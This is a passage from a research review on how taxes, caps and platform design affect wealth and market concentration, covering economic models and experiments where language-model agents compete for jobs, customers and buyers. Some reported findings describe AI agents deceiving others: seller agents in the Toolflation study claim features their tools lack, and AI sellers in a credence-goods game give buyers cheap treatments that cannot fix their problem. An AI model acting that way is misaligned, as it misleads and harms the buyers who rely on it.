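For larger groups, the evidence comes from simulations. Banzhaf (2020), in *The Effects of Taxes on Wealth Inequality in Artificial Chemistry Models*, tested flat income taxes of 5, 30 and 60 percent and a progressive tax that rose from 30 to 75 percent. In a yard-sale economy of 1,000 agents, even the high rates reduced inequality only slightly. When one agent owns nearly everything, the others have little to stake, so there are few gains to tax. Wagner cites this work as showing that an income tax on gains does not prevent condensation. The simulation can't prove that because it stops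 after a set number of trades, but it suggests that such a tax does little to slow condensation in this model.

Taxing income can be more effective when agents don't trade, as in *Rich or poor* (Castro de Oliveira, 2017). In that model, each agent's wealth grows by a random factor every year, for example doubling or staying the same with equal probability, and then the agent pays tax. A tax on annual gains leads to the same long-run outcomes as a tax on wealth. Whether an income tax works therefore depends on whether agents get rich at one another's expense or through their own growth.

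### Progressive and regressive rates

The tax rate in Castro de Oliveira's model can rise or fall with an agent's share of total wealth. One agent ends up with everything if the poor pay higher rates than the rich, while several agents keep some of the wealth indefinitely if the rich pay more. A flat rate is the borderline case. Without redistribution, it takes the same fraction from everyone, so it leaves their shares unchanged and doesn't stop the slow drift towards a single owner.

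Progressive tax rates alone leave nearly all the wealth with a small group, because shares fall steeply from one rank to the next. Castro de Oliveira concludes that a government that wants to avoid this must also redistribute the tax revenue.

Regressive taxes can make concentration hard to reverse. *Phase Transitions in Economic Inequality* (Giordano, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) models 1,000 agents. At every step, a newcomer with random wealth replaces the poorest agent, and a tax on everyone determines how much the newcomer can receive. When the tax is regressive and low, a few agents become so rich that they never face replacement. Raising the tax far enough ends their dominance abruptly. The tax can then fall some way below that level before a few agents dominate again, so undoing concentration takes a higher tax than preventing it. Proportional and progressive taxes did not produce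 this difference. A registration fee that is the same for every owner would be regressive in this sense, because it takes a larger fraction of a poorer owner's wealth.

Exempting poorer agents from a tax doesn't necessarily reduce inequality. *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach* (Lima, Vieira and Anteneodo, 2020) studies a tax on only the wealth above a threshold in the yard-sale model. If the tax rate is fixed, raising the threshold exempts more agents but leaves less revenue to redistribute, and inequality can rise. If the rate increases to keep revenue constant, a higher threshold reduces inequality. When the rate becomes very high, hardly any agents can stay above the threshold, and the tax works like a cap.

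### When redistribution slows growth

None of these models lets the tax affect how fast total wealth grows. Vieira dos Santos (2026), in *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model*, adds this effect. Each agent's wealth grows by a random factor, and a flat tax at rate *A* takes part of it and returns the proceeds equally. The average growth factor per period is

1.05 − *γA*,

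where *γ* measures how strongly the tax discourages productive activity. If *γ* is 0.4, a 12 percent tax cuts growth from 5 percent per period to 0.2 percent.

At a *γ* of 1.2, inequality falls until the tax reaches about 56 percent, then rises. The tax lowers the average return but not the size of the random part, so luck accounts for more of the difference between agents. Beyond 56 percent, this effect outweighs the redistribution. At that rate, however, average wealth is already shrinking by about 62 percent per period. More tax therefore doesn't always mean less inequality, but this example gives little reason to worry about that at moderate rates.

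In another version, administration uses up some of the revenue. This also slows growth and weakens the tax, but a higher rate still always reduces inequality. The value of *γ* is an assumption throughout, so a government can't use the model to estimate how much a real tax would slow growth.

### A tax in the share equation

The same kind of tax can be added to the replicator equation, in which agents differ in capability. If *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of total wealth, *g*ᵢ its growth rate and *ḡ* the average growth rate, then

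change in *s*ᵢ per period = *s*ᵢ × (*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*) + *t* × (1/*N* − *s*ᵢ).

The new term lowers any share above 1/*N* and raises any share below it. The leader's share stops growing when the tax removes as much as the leader's advantage adds.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a published result. Two agents compete. One grows at 10 percent per period and the other doesn't grow, so the leader's growth advantage is 0.10. The tax doesn't affect either growth rate.

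| Tax *t* per period | Leader's final share | HHI | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 9,100 | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 6,900 | 8.1% |
| 0.10 | 71% | 5,900 | 7.1% |
| 0.20 | 62% | 5,300 | 6.2% |

A low tax keeps the weaker agent from disappearing but leaves the market highly concentrated. Holding the leader to a 60 percent share requires a tax of 0.24 per period, and holding it to 55 percent requires about 0.50. The result depends on the ratio of the tax to the leader's advantage. If that advantage doubles to 0.20, a tax of 0.10 lets the leader reach 81 percent instead of 71. A government would therefore have to adjust the rate as capabilities changed, and the leader would start gaining share again as soon as the tax ended.

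*Effect of tax dynamics on linearly growing processes under stochastic resetting* (2022) gives a similar result for unequal agents, using a different model. Each agent's wealth grows by a fixed amount per unit of time, with occasional random resets, and everyone receives an equal share of the tax revenue. Under a uniform tax rate, faster-growing agents still end up richer on average. If the rate is proportional to an agent's growth, average wealth is equal at a critical level of tax. Above that level, faster-growing agents end up poorer than slower ones, which would punish owners for improving their agents.

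The effect of redistribution also depends on who receives the payments. Suppose the leader's owner in the two-agent example splits its business into nine registered agents, while its rival has one. If each agent receives an equal payment, the leader's owner collects 90 percent of the tax revenue. At a tax of 0.10, its share settles at 95 percent instead of 71. The tax works as intended only if the payments are divided among owners rather than agents.

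### A cap in the share equation

A cap has no effect until the leader reaches it. In another invented example, three agents each start with a third of the market and grow at 10, 5 and 0 percent per period. No agent may hold more than 40 percent of the market. Whatever the leader gains beyond that goes to the agents still below the cap, in proportion to their shares.

The leader reaches the cap after about 4 periods and the second agent after about 14, which leaves 20 percent for the third. Average growth is then

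0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 0% = 6%.

Without the cap, the leader's share would approach 100 percent and average growth would approach 10 percent. Other caps give different results:

| Cap | Final shares | HHI | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 60 / 40 / 0 | 5,200 | 8% |
| 50% | 50 / 50 / 0 | 5,000 | 7.5% |
| 40% | 40 / 40 / 20 | 3,600 | 6% |
| One third | 33 / 33 / 33 | 3,300 | 5% |

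With three agents, a cap below one third is impossible because their shares couldn't add up to 100 percent. Unlike the tax, a cap limits the leader to the same share even if its advantage doubles.

The 6 percent figure assumes that the leader's excess growth reaches its rivals, for instance because it has to sell them some of its capacity. If the leader turns customers away instead and the third agent can't expand to serve them, the total market can't grow, because the two agents at the cap can grow only as fast as the market and the third isn't growing. How much a cap slows the market's growth therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can take on the extra work.

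Limiting the leader doesn't reduce average growth, or the quality of work, if the leader is ahead only through luck. If all three agents grow at 10 percent, average growth is 10 percent however the market is divided. The tax doesn't reduce average growth either, provided it doesn't discourage investment.

### What the growth figures leave out

The equation measures growth in sales or wealth but leaves out the prices buyers pay. An agent with the whole market can raise its price, and some buyers will then go without. In the textbook case, with linear demand and a constant cost per job, a monopolist sells half as much as competing sellers who charge only their costs. If the uncapped market grows at 10 percent per period and the capped one at 6 percent, the monopolist's output takes about 19 periods to catch up. Three sellers might also charge more than their costs, especially if their agents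 learn to avoid undercutting one another, so the benefit of the cap could be smaller than this comparison suggests.

Growth rates are also fixed in the equation, but real owners can decide how much to spend on improving their agents. A monopolist might spend less because it has no rivals. If its growth fell from 10 to 6 percent, the cap in the example would not reduce growth. If competition raised the second agent's growth from 5 to 10 percent, the 40/40/20 market would grow at 8 percent instead of 6. But a cap can also discourage innovation, because an owner that already has 40 percent of the market can't win more customers by improving its agent. It would still have a reason to cut costs, since it could keep the savings as profit.

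## Experiments in which AI agents compete for jobs

Chiu and colleagues simulate a freelance platform, AI-Work, that has clients, bids and ratings, which the models in the last two sections lack. The simulation can run with agents that act at random, which isolates the effect of the platform's rules, or with language models that choose their own strategy.

In each round, an agent either bids or trains. If it bids, it names up to five jobs in order of preference and a price for each. If it trains, it earns nothing that round but closes a tenth of the gap between its current skill and perfect skill. Each agent has a public rating for each type of job, which averages its past results and gives recent ones more weight. Pay is a flat fee, so bad work hurts an agent only through its rating.

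The platform scores every bid as

rating^0.6 × (client's budget / price)^0.4

and adds a little randomness to represent clients' personal tastes. It then matches jobs with high-scoring bidders that still have room. A capacity limit sets how many jobs one agent may take in a round.

With these weights, an agent with a rating of 0.6 has to bid 46 percent less than an agent with a rating of 0.9 to get the same score. If the weight on price is 0.7 instead of 0.4, a 16 percent discount is enough. A high rating therefore protects the leader less when clients care more about price.

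Agents can probably catch up with a leader more easily in AI-Work than on a real platform. Under the default settings, each new result halves the weight of all earlier ones, so a long record of good work counts for little. An agent whose bids fail still gets some training and a new public test score.

### Capacity and the variety of work

Chiu and colleagues ran the platform with 100 agents that could each do several jobs at once. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. When they raised the capacity limit from one job per agent to eight, the Gini coefficient rose sharply if there were few types of job, and much less if there were many.

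If 16 jobs are on offer and all the clients prefer the same agents, a limit of one job per agent spreads the work over 16 agents, while a limit of eight lets two agents do all of it. The limit makes less difference when there are more types of job, because clients no longer all prefer the same agents. For example, a high rating for translation doesn't help an agent that bids on bookkeeping.

All the agents in these runs acted at random, and by default every agent starts with the same skill. The results therefore show how ratings and capacity can turn luck into concentration, but not whether more capable agents win.

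The drop to 0.24 could also hide concentration within each type of job. If 100 agents specialise in 64 types, each type has fewer than two specialists on average, so one agent could win nearly all the jobs of that type. The drop may depend on AI-Work keeping a separate rating for each type. If clients who trusted a model's code also trusted its translations, variety would give rivals less protection.

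Language models produced a similar pattern in a later test, in which Chiu and colleagues averaged five runs for each market size:

| Agents | Types of job | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.57 |

Half the agents in each market had a better prompt than the other half, so both capability and luck contributed to these figures. Markets with more types of job were again less concentrated. The reason larger markets were more concentrated is less clear. Part of the rise is arithmetic, since the Gini coefficient for eight agents can't exceed 0.875. Chiu and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer jobs per agent, but they had increased the number of jobs roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

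### A tournament of language models

Chiu and colleagues compared eight models from 2025 directly by entering them in the same market, along with two simple rules. The "specialist" rule bids on jobs in a fixed order at 90 percent of the client's budget, and the "greedy" rule bids on the best-paid jobs at 80 percent. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with 16 jobs a round and a capacity limit of 3. The table shows averages over ten runs, with shares measured in money earned.

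| Agent | Share | Winning price, % of budget | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55 | 3.34 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74 | 2.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78 | 3.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73 | 3.36 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79 | 3.05 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76 | 3.10 |
| Specialist rule | 7.1% | 91 | 2.82 |
| Greedy rule | 5.2% | 80 | 3.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86 | 2.68 |

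The HHI of these shares is about 1,160, compared with 1,000 for ten equal competitors, so by this measure the market is close to evenly split. The shares add up to 101.3 percent, and scaling them to 100 percent lowers the HHI to about 1,130.

But averaging over runs can hide concentration within each run, just as a weekly HHI can hide daily concentration if a different agent wins each day. The average HHI within runs equals the HHI of the average shares plus the sum of the variances of the agents' shares across runs. Chiu and colleagues' margins of error imply that these variances add up to roughly 500. The average HHI within runs was therefore about 1,700, close to that of a market with six equal competitors.

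*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes calculating the HHI over a moving window to detect temporary leads within a run.

The capacity limit matters even more for interpreting the result, because it ruled out anything close to a monopoly. With a limit of 3 jobs, no agent could do more than 19 percent of the work in a round in which all 16 jobs were taken, though its share of the money could be somewhat higher if it won the best-paid ones. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether the leading model would have taken the whole market without the limit.

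The tournament does show that a good rating wasn't enough to win. GPT-OSS-120B and the greedy rule had almost identical ratings, but the model earned nearly three times as much money. It charged far less and won 93 percent of its bids. GPT-5 came second with one of the lowest ratings. The models didn't do the work they bid for. A formula generated each result from the agent's simulated skill, so the tournament compares how well the models set prices, chose jobs and decided when to train. The ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-5's share has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, enough to cover the gap between second and seventh place.

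### A lead from a better prompt

Even copies of one model can differ greatly in strategy. Chiu and colleagues wrote a prompt scaffold, a set of instructions under which an agent judges its own true skill, works out what its rivals are doing and plans several rounds ahead before it acts. In 25 markets where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, agents with the scaffold averaged 14.3 percent of the market, about 1.5 times the average for agents with standard prompts (9.7 or 9.3 percent, depending on the prompt).

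The length of the instructions doesn't explain the gain. In a separate test with more competitors, market share was 6.1 percent with the scaffold and 3.6 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 2.8 percent with scaffolds of similar length whose headings had little to do with the market.

This is good evidence that a modest improvement in strategy can bring a much larger share. It is weaker evidence for lasting concentration, because the whole advantage is a prompt of a few hundred words that a rival could copy in minutes. In the replicator model, an advantage that rivals copy this quickly barely changes the final shares. An owner could try to keep the prompt secret, but competitors could still write their own.

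### Two restaurants and fifty customers

Some advantages are harder to copy. In *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment on competition between language models, GPT-4 ran two restaurants in a simulated town and played their 50 customers. Each day, the agent running each restaurant saw its rival's menu, reviews and customer numbers, and could then change its own menu, hire chefs and advertise. The customers then read the menus and reviews, chose where to eat and sometimes left reviews.

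Zhao and colleagues called a run winner-take-all if one restaurant held more than 80 percent of the customers from day 5 through day 15, the last day. This happened in six of nine runs in which customers chose individually. In one run, the leader began with a better and cheaper menu. Its first customers gave it an average score of 7.2, compared with 6.0 for its rival. The higher score attracted more customers, and their comments helped the restaurant improve further. The rival had few customers and so learned little about what to change.

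Imitation didn't prevent this. The restaurants copied each other's ideas in every run, but a restaurant that copies a popular dish doesn't get the reviews that came with it. The same model ran both restaurants, so the outcome can't be due to one having a stronger model. A small difference on the first day may have been enough to cause it, as long as the leader had room for more than 40 of the 50 customers.

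When many of the customers ate in groups and chose a restaurant by majority after a discussion, one restaurant took nearly all the business in only one of six runs. Individual diners mentioned a restaurant's reputation about four times as often as a wish to try something new, while groups mentioned novelty more often than reputation. This interest in novelty gave the weaker restaurant a chance to earn reviews. But each run cost $50 to $90, so there were few runs, and a difference this large between runs with and without groups would appear about 12 percent of the time even if grouping had no effect. The experiment provides stronger evidence that reviews can produce a single winner than that groups prevent it.

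A platform could create the same opportunity deliberately. Chiu and colleagues suggest giving agents with lower ratings a better chance of being matched with jobs, though they don't test this.

### When agents can go bankrupt

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard project, goes further by guaranteeing every newcomer a trial. In its market, agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. All the agents run on the same language model and differ only in their prompts. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent acting when the task succeeds collects the reward.

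Suppose a planner pays 2 to go first, an executor then pays the planner 3, and the executor's step earns a reward of 5. The planner gains 1 and the executor gains 2. The planner profits even though it receives no reward, because its step left the problem in a state that the executor could profit from.

Every agent also pays rent. The researchers replace agents whose balance falls below zero with amended versions, and occasionally copy the richest agents with small changes. Useful agents and their descendants accumulate wealth and therefore act more often. But an agent's bid is fixed from the start, so getting richer doesn't raise it. A new agent wins the first auction it is eligible for because its bid is slightly above its competitors' bids. An established agent therefore can't use its wealth to keep a newcomer from being tried.

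Qi and colleagues tested whether a generalist would monopolise this economy. They added an agent with all four research tools to a group of specialists that had one tool each, and gave them financial questions. The generalist briefly multiplied after about 11 tasks, then fell back to a single agent. The specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. These specialists' prompts had become more precise about a narrow task, while the generalist's had accumulated broad cautions.

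This supports the idea that niches can protect specialists, but the test was easy. The generalist had more tools but not a stronger model. The payment rule rewards agents for helping one another, which competing freelancers have little reason to do. The societies were also small, with 10 to 17 agents (John, 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*).

Adding new agents improved the quality of answers as well as competition. The full system averaged 52.5 percent on the financial questions, compared with 26 percent without replacements for failed agents and 33.5 percent without copies of rich agents. However, the market didn't always beat a single agent. On mathematics problems, one unrestricted agent with the same model scored 51.9 percent, while the market averaged 43.9 percent across runs and scored 57 percent in its best run.

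In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) studied 25 AI agents in a market for real tasks such as coding and data analysis. Each agent had to hire others for its own tasks and could earn money by doing theirs. The agents ran on five different models, with five private skills that they couldn't share. The researchers removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Trade became less concentrated over 24 rounds. The Gini coefficient of final wealth was 0.33, compared with 0.42 when agents did their own tasks, probably in part because trading let agents hand over work that didn't suit their skills.

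Agents in *Diagon* can also turn money into capability, because they pay for the model that carries out each job and for how long it reasons. This is part of the feedback loop that Tomašev and colleagues worry about, yet no agent dominated the market. Competition may have been too weak to produce a winner. Rewards were at least five times the normal cost of the work, so an agent with little money could probably afford a good model too. Agents were copied only once every six rounds, so even if every copy had come from one family, that family could have grown from one agent to at most five of the 25.

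When Liu and colleagues sped up selection by replacing three agents every three rounds, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. When agents could see which model their trading partners ran on, they traded much more with agents on their own model. A provider with many agents could benefit from this even if its model were no better than others.

### When agents stake their wealth

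The clearest case of a single winner comes from an experiment in which agents had to risk their wealth again in every round. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet on the same hidden fact. One received a perfect signal, and the other two received signals that were wrong 10 percent and 25 percent of the time. After each round, the agents that had bet on the right outcome divided the pool in proportion to their bets. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect signal held at least 99.9 percent of all wealth in all five runs.

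This result matches the theory of Kelly betting. If the agents bet according to their information, the ratio of the leader's wealth to its closest rival's should grow by about 38 percent per round, reaching 99 to 1 after about 14 rounds. All the agents used the same model, so the lead came entirely from better information. Outside the laboratory, an agent's owner might get such an advantage from exclusive data.

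Qian also gave two agents identical signals, expecting them to end up equally rich. They did in two of the four runs that produced a usable result, but ended far apart in the other two. Agents often bet everything on one outcome, so a single round in which the two happened to bet differently could ruin one of them permanently. Qian suggests that smaller stakes or a minimum level of wealth would avoid this problem, but didn't test either.

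The market was deliberately harsh. No new agents could enter, and existing ones could neither save part of their wealth nor buy better signals. The experiment shows how quickly wealth concentrates when some agents have a lasting advantage and all wealth is reinvested, but it doesn't test whether agents can use wealth to gain a larger advantage.

Agents that can choose whether to reinvest may not do so at all. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town run by 100 language-model agents, which earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. The researchers gave 20 of them extra cash, and long afterwards the recipients still held 96.7 percent of it. The distribution of wealth barely changed over two simulated weeks. Such hoarding would stop a lead from compounding, but it may not be a stable trait of AI agents. Changing the underlying model altered every outcome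 the researchers measured, and an owner who wanted growth could tell an agent to invest.

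## Experiments in which AI agents choose the supplier

AI-Work added randomness to its scores to represent clients' personal tastes. If clients let AI agents choose for them, much of that variety could disappear. Suppose 100 people compare two almost equally good translators. Each person judges a little differently, so perhaps 55 pick the better one. If 100 copies of one AI agent make the comparison, they will probably all pick the same translator, who then gets nearly all the work. If the model misjudges, that will be the worse translator. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, in which many buyers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms with similar preferences, and so make the same choices and mistakes. It can concentrate a market before any supplier's lead has had time to compound.

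In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play a game that economists had earlier run with human subjects. Four sellers offer to fix a problem that buyers can't diagnose themselves, as a car mechanic does, and four buyers each choose a seller or stay out. Sellers that attracted any buyers had 3.0 each on average, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment. Since about 3.1 AI buyers took part in a typical round, nearly all of them went to one seller. The AI buyers paid less than the human buyers had, but the sellers gave almost every buyer with a serious problem a cheap treatment that couldn't fix it. The 3.0 average is for single rounds, so it doesn't show whether the same seller kept winning.

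AI agents may also be slow to diversify their choices when doing so would benefit them. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models kept making similar choices even when the rewards favoured different ones, while human players diversified. A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), finds early signs that AI agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but little research on how this affects whole markets.

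### A month in a freight market

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 50 shipper agents each had one load to send every day for 30 days, and 20 carriers competed for the work. Each agent saw every carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialty, and ranked three carriers. The platform offered the load to them in that order until one had room. If all three were full, the load went undelivered and the shipper paid for the delay.

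The agents ran on three small models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study covers 226 simulated months. In 100 of them, simple rules replaced the AI agents for comparison. In the other 126, the AI agents made about 190,000 choices.

The main measure of concentration is the top-3 share, the share of first choices that go to the three most popular carriers, with each choice losing 5 percent of its weight per day. On the first day, this share averaged 79 percent. A single favourite attracted up to 38 of the 50 requests, or 76 percent, though even the largest carriers had room for only four or five average loads. When choosing among the same carriers, models from all three providers had the same favourite. In the market described most fully, it was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers with an established rating.

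Two feedback loops then had opposite effects on popular carriers. Carriers earned reviews only for loads they carried, so ratings helped those that were already popular. Prices counteracted this, because a carrier that turned away as much freight as it could carry raised its price by 10 percent the next day. In one run, the most popular carrier's price reached the upper limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent.

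Agents turned to cheaper carriers with few or no reviews. One of these had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and ended with a rating of 0.84. By the end of the month the top-3 share had fallen to about 43 percent, still well above the 18 percent expected from random choice. This correction came at the shippers' expense, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and their surplus (the value of the service minus what they paid) halved.

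To find out what spread the shippers across carriers, the researchers slowed price adjustment to a fifth of its normal speed. The favourite lost its lead more slowly but still ended with only 15 to 17 percent of first choices. Capacity limits caused most of the shift, because full carriers had to turn away loads, which rivals then took. This is a reason for caution about markets in which the suppliers are AI agents. A supplier that can copy itself could serve all 38 shippers without needing to raise its price, so it might keep its first-day share.

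AI agents' choices still varied more than those made by a fixed formula. When every shipper ranked all 20 carriers by the same formula, only 23 percent of loads got a carrier, compared with about 90 percent when AI agents chose.

### How many suppliers each agent sees

The platform can control concentration by changing how many carriers it shows each agent. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random selection of 3, 5, 10, 15 or all 20 carriers. With GPT agents, the top three carriers' final combined share stayed between 26 and 31 percent for lists of up to ten, then rose to 40 percent at 15 and 43 percent at 20. With Gemini agents, it reached 51 percent when the list included all 20.

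Most of this effect comes from how often the favourite is listed. If each list shows 3 of the 20 carriers, the favourite appears on only 15 percent of lists, so the other 85 percent of shippers can't choose it. Showing all 20 carriers makes it available to every shipper. Longer lists didn't make the agents more likely to pick the favourite when it was listed. For GPT agents, that chance fell from 57 percent with three carriers to 14 percent with 20.

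Claude agents didn't follow the pattern. They had the same favourite as the others on the first day, but their final top-3 share stayed between 25 and 31 percent at every list length. The study shows that the buyers' model can affect market structure, but it doesn't establish why Claude agents differed. A newer version of Claude might behave differently.

A short list thus limits the favourite's share much as a legal cap would, but it also hides the best supplier from most buyers. Shippers with shorter lists still had a higher surplus in this simulation. However, the researchers had designed the market so that a carrier's reliability affected only its reviews, not its deliveries, and an agent lost nothing by choosing a badly rated carrier. Short lists would be less attractive in markets where bad work is expensive.

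### What the platform shows

The researchers also tried four other changes, using GPT agents and the full list of 20:

| Change | Final top-3 share |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% |
| Divide the shippers among the three providers' models | 41% |
| Keep the list in a fixed order | about 42% |
| Show how popular each carrier is | about 44% |

The 46 percent is an average of ten runs, five of which gave the 43 percent above. Showing remaining capacity was the only intervention with a clear effect. It cut concentration by about a third and raised the shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. Agents could see when the favourite carrier was already full that day and ask another one first. The HHI of first-day requests fell from 3,100 to 1,100, and with far less crowding there was less pressure on prices to rise. The shippers' gain came partly from more loads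 reaching their destination, not only from the carriers' earnings.

The platform normally shuffled every list, so the experiment tested whether a fixed order would increase concentration. It made no clear difference. However, each change had only five runs, which could easily miss a modest effect. Mixing the models came closest to having a clear effect, and it probably didn't do more because all three already favoured the same supplier.

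Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability didn't reduce concentration either. But reliability never affected delivery, so this is weak evidence about markets where it does. The experiment is also limited because all 50 agents used the same prompt template, apart from a stated priority such as low cost or reliability. Companies that build their own agents would probably agree less in their first-day choices.

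Showing suppliers' capacity helps only if that capacity can run out. A platform for AI agents could display waiting times when computing power is scarce.

### The first offer wins

Agents in the freight market chose from a complete list, but in many markets offers arrive one at a time. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, every customer and business had its own AI agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. In the larger version, 100 customers wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, from 300 Mexican restaurants. Another set of tests used building contractors.

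The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. In one case the ratio was only 4.5, with GPT-4.1 accepting 60 percent of first offers and 13.3 percent of third offers when it hired contractors. These ratios compare how often agents accepted early and late offers, but don't measure how much worse a fast offer could be and still win.

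The experiment didn't follow sellers' shares over time, but its results imply that sales could become concentrated. A seller that always answers first could win 60 to 100 percent of sales with a lead of a few milliseconds, and its owner could then spend the income on computing power to keep it fastest.

The order of search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in one list, the leading models chose each about equally often. A platform might therefore reduce the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together, though Bansal and colleagues don't test this.

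Longer lists of search results made customers worse off in this experiment too. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered the total benefit to customers by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The cause this time was poor matches rather than crowding, because most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and those few were more often unsuitable when the list was longer.

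### Do later models still take the first offer?

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the first-offer test with newer ones. The closest evidence comes from a test in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 acted as a seller and could negotiate with several buyers before closing a deal. Without reasoning, it talked to 1.1 buyers on average, so it usually had nothing to compare, and it sold to the best buyer 69.1 percent of the time. With high reasoning, it talked to 3.8 buyers on average but sold to the best one only 46.5 percent of the time.

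Further evidence on list order is mixed. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models book hotels in New York. Five small or older models chose the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to what the hotels offered. But *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that when two tools had identical listings, putting one first raised its share of selections by about 72 percentage points with the two smaller GPT-5.4 models, while Claude tended to prefer the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shoppers strongly prefer whatever is listed first.

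A plausible reading is that newer models compare options when they can see a difference and rely on the order of the options when they can't. It is still unknown whether they would wait for a second offer.

### When sellers write for AI buyers

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, measured sellers' shares with recent models on both sides of the market. They took real data tools from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran each one in advance to see which questions it could answer. The buyers were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each working inside its provider's coding agent. They chose a tool for each of 360 questions per platform, based only on a short description of each tool.

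With the vendors' own descriptions, agents chose the most capable tool about 63 percent of the time on Amazon and 80 percent on Instagram. Most of this concentration reflected real quality, although the best Amazon tool had a fairly small lead in capability. It could answer 92 percent of the questions, compared with 83 percent for the next best.

Tang and colleagues then gave every tool a seller agent, told it only to get the tool chosen more often, and let it rewrite the description 19 times. In seven of the ten combinations of platform and seller model, the best tool lost at least ten points:

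| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

With four of the five seller models, the lost choices went to other capable tools, and buyers got about as many answers as before. Sellers using the fifth model, Gemini, claimed features that their tools didn't have and copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all sounded alike. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list 61 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 25 percent before. On Amazon, they got answers to about 30 percent of their questions, down from 89 percent and close to the 28 percent that random choice would give.

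That market had become less concentrated by the usual measures because buyers could no longer tell good tools from bad ones and the researchers shuffled the list for every question. If a platform had always listed the same tool first, that tool could have taken most of the market.

Gemini's sellers largely stopped exaggerating when they were asked, in one extra sentence of the prompt, to claim only what their tools return. Vendors have little reason to add that sentence. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show buyers a record of what each tool delivers, since platforms can observe the tools at work.

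### Whether different models want the same things

Mixing models can spread demand only if the models disagree. They mostly agreed at first in the freight study but disagreed sharply in one of the Amazon tool markets. In that market, with descriptions written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best tool received 90 percent of Claude's choices and 8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its average share of 49 percent doesn't show its near-monopoly among the buyers using Claude.

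The hotel bookings also varied widely. From the same sets of hotels, GPT-5.4 chose rooms costing $247 a night on average, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose rooms costing $393. Kireyev also found that two models from the same provider were no more alike in the hotel chains they favored than two from different providers. The number of providers that buyers use is therefore a poor guide to how varied their choices will be.

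*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a simulated online store. The agents often concentrated on a few products and never chose some of the others, and updating the model could drastically change the products' market shares. A seller can thus gain or lose most of its customers because an AI company it has no dealings with updates a model.

Familiar brands may have a more durable advantage. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models preferred a known brand to an invented one with identical specifications. Adding claims of clinical trials or customer testimonials to the invented brand's description overcame this preference 50 to 73 percent of the time, while sales pressure, such as warnings of limited stock, did so about 10 to 13 percent of the time. Newcomers can therefore compete with known brands, but a dishonest seller could invent trials or testimonials as easily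 as an honest one could cite real ones.

AI agents that work for buyers could also weaken a platform's control over who gets the sale and shift sales away from its own business, provided the platform lets them see all the offers. Amazon uses an algorithm called the BuyBox to pick a default seller when several offer the same product. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared its choices with those of language models. The BuyBox heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped, while the models gave more weight to sellers' ratings and prices.

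## Experiments in which stronger agents bargain with weaker ones

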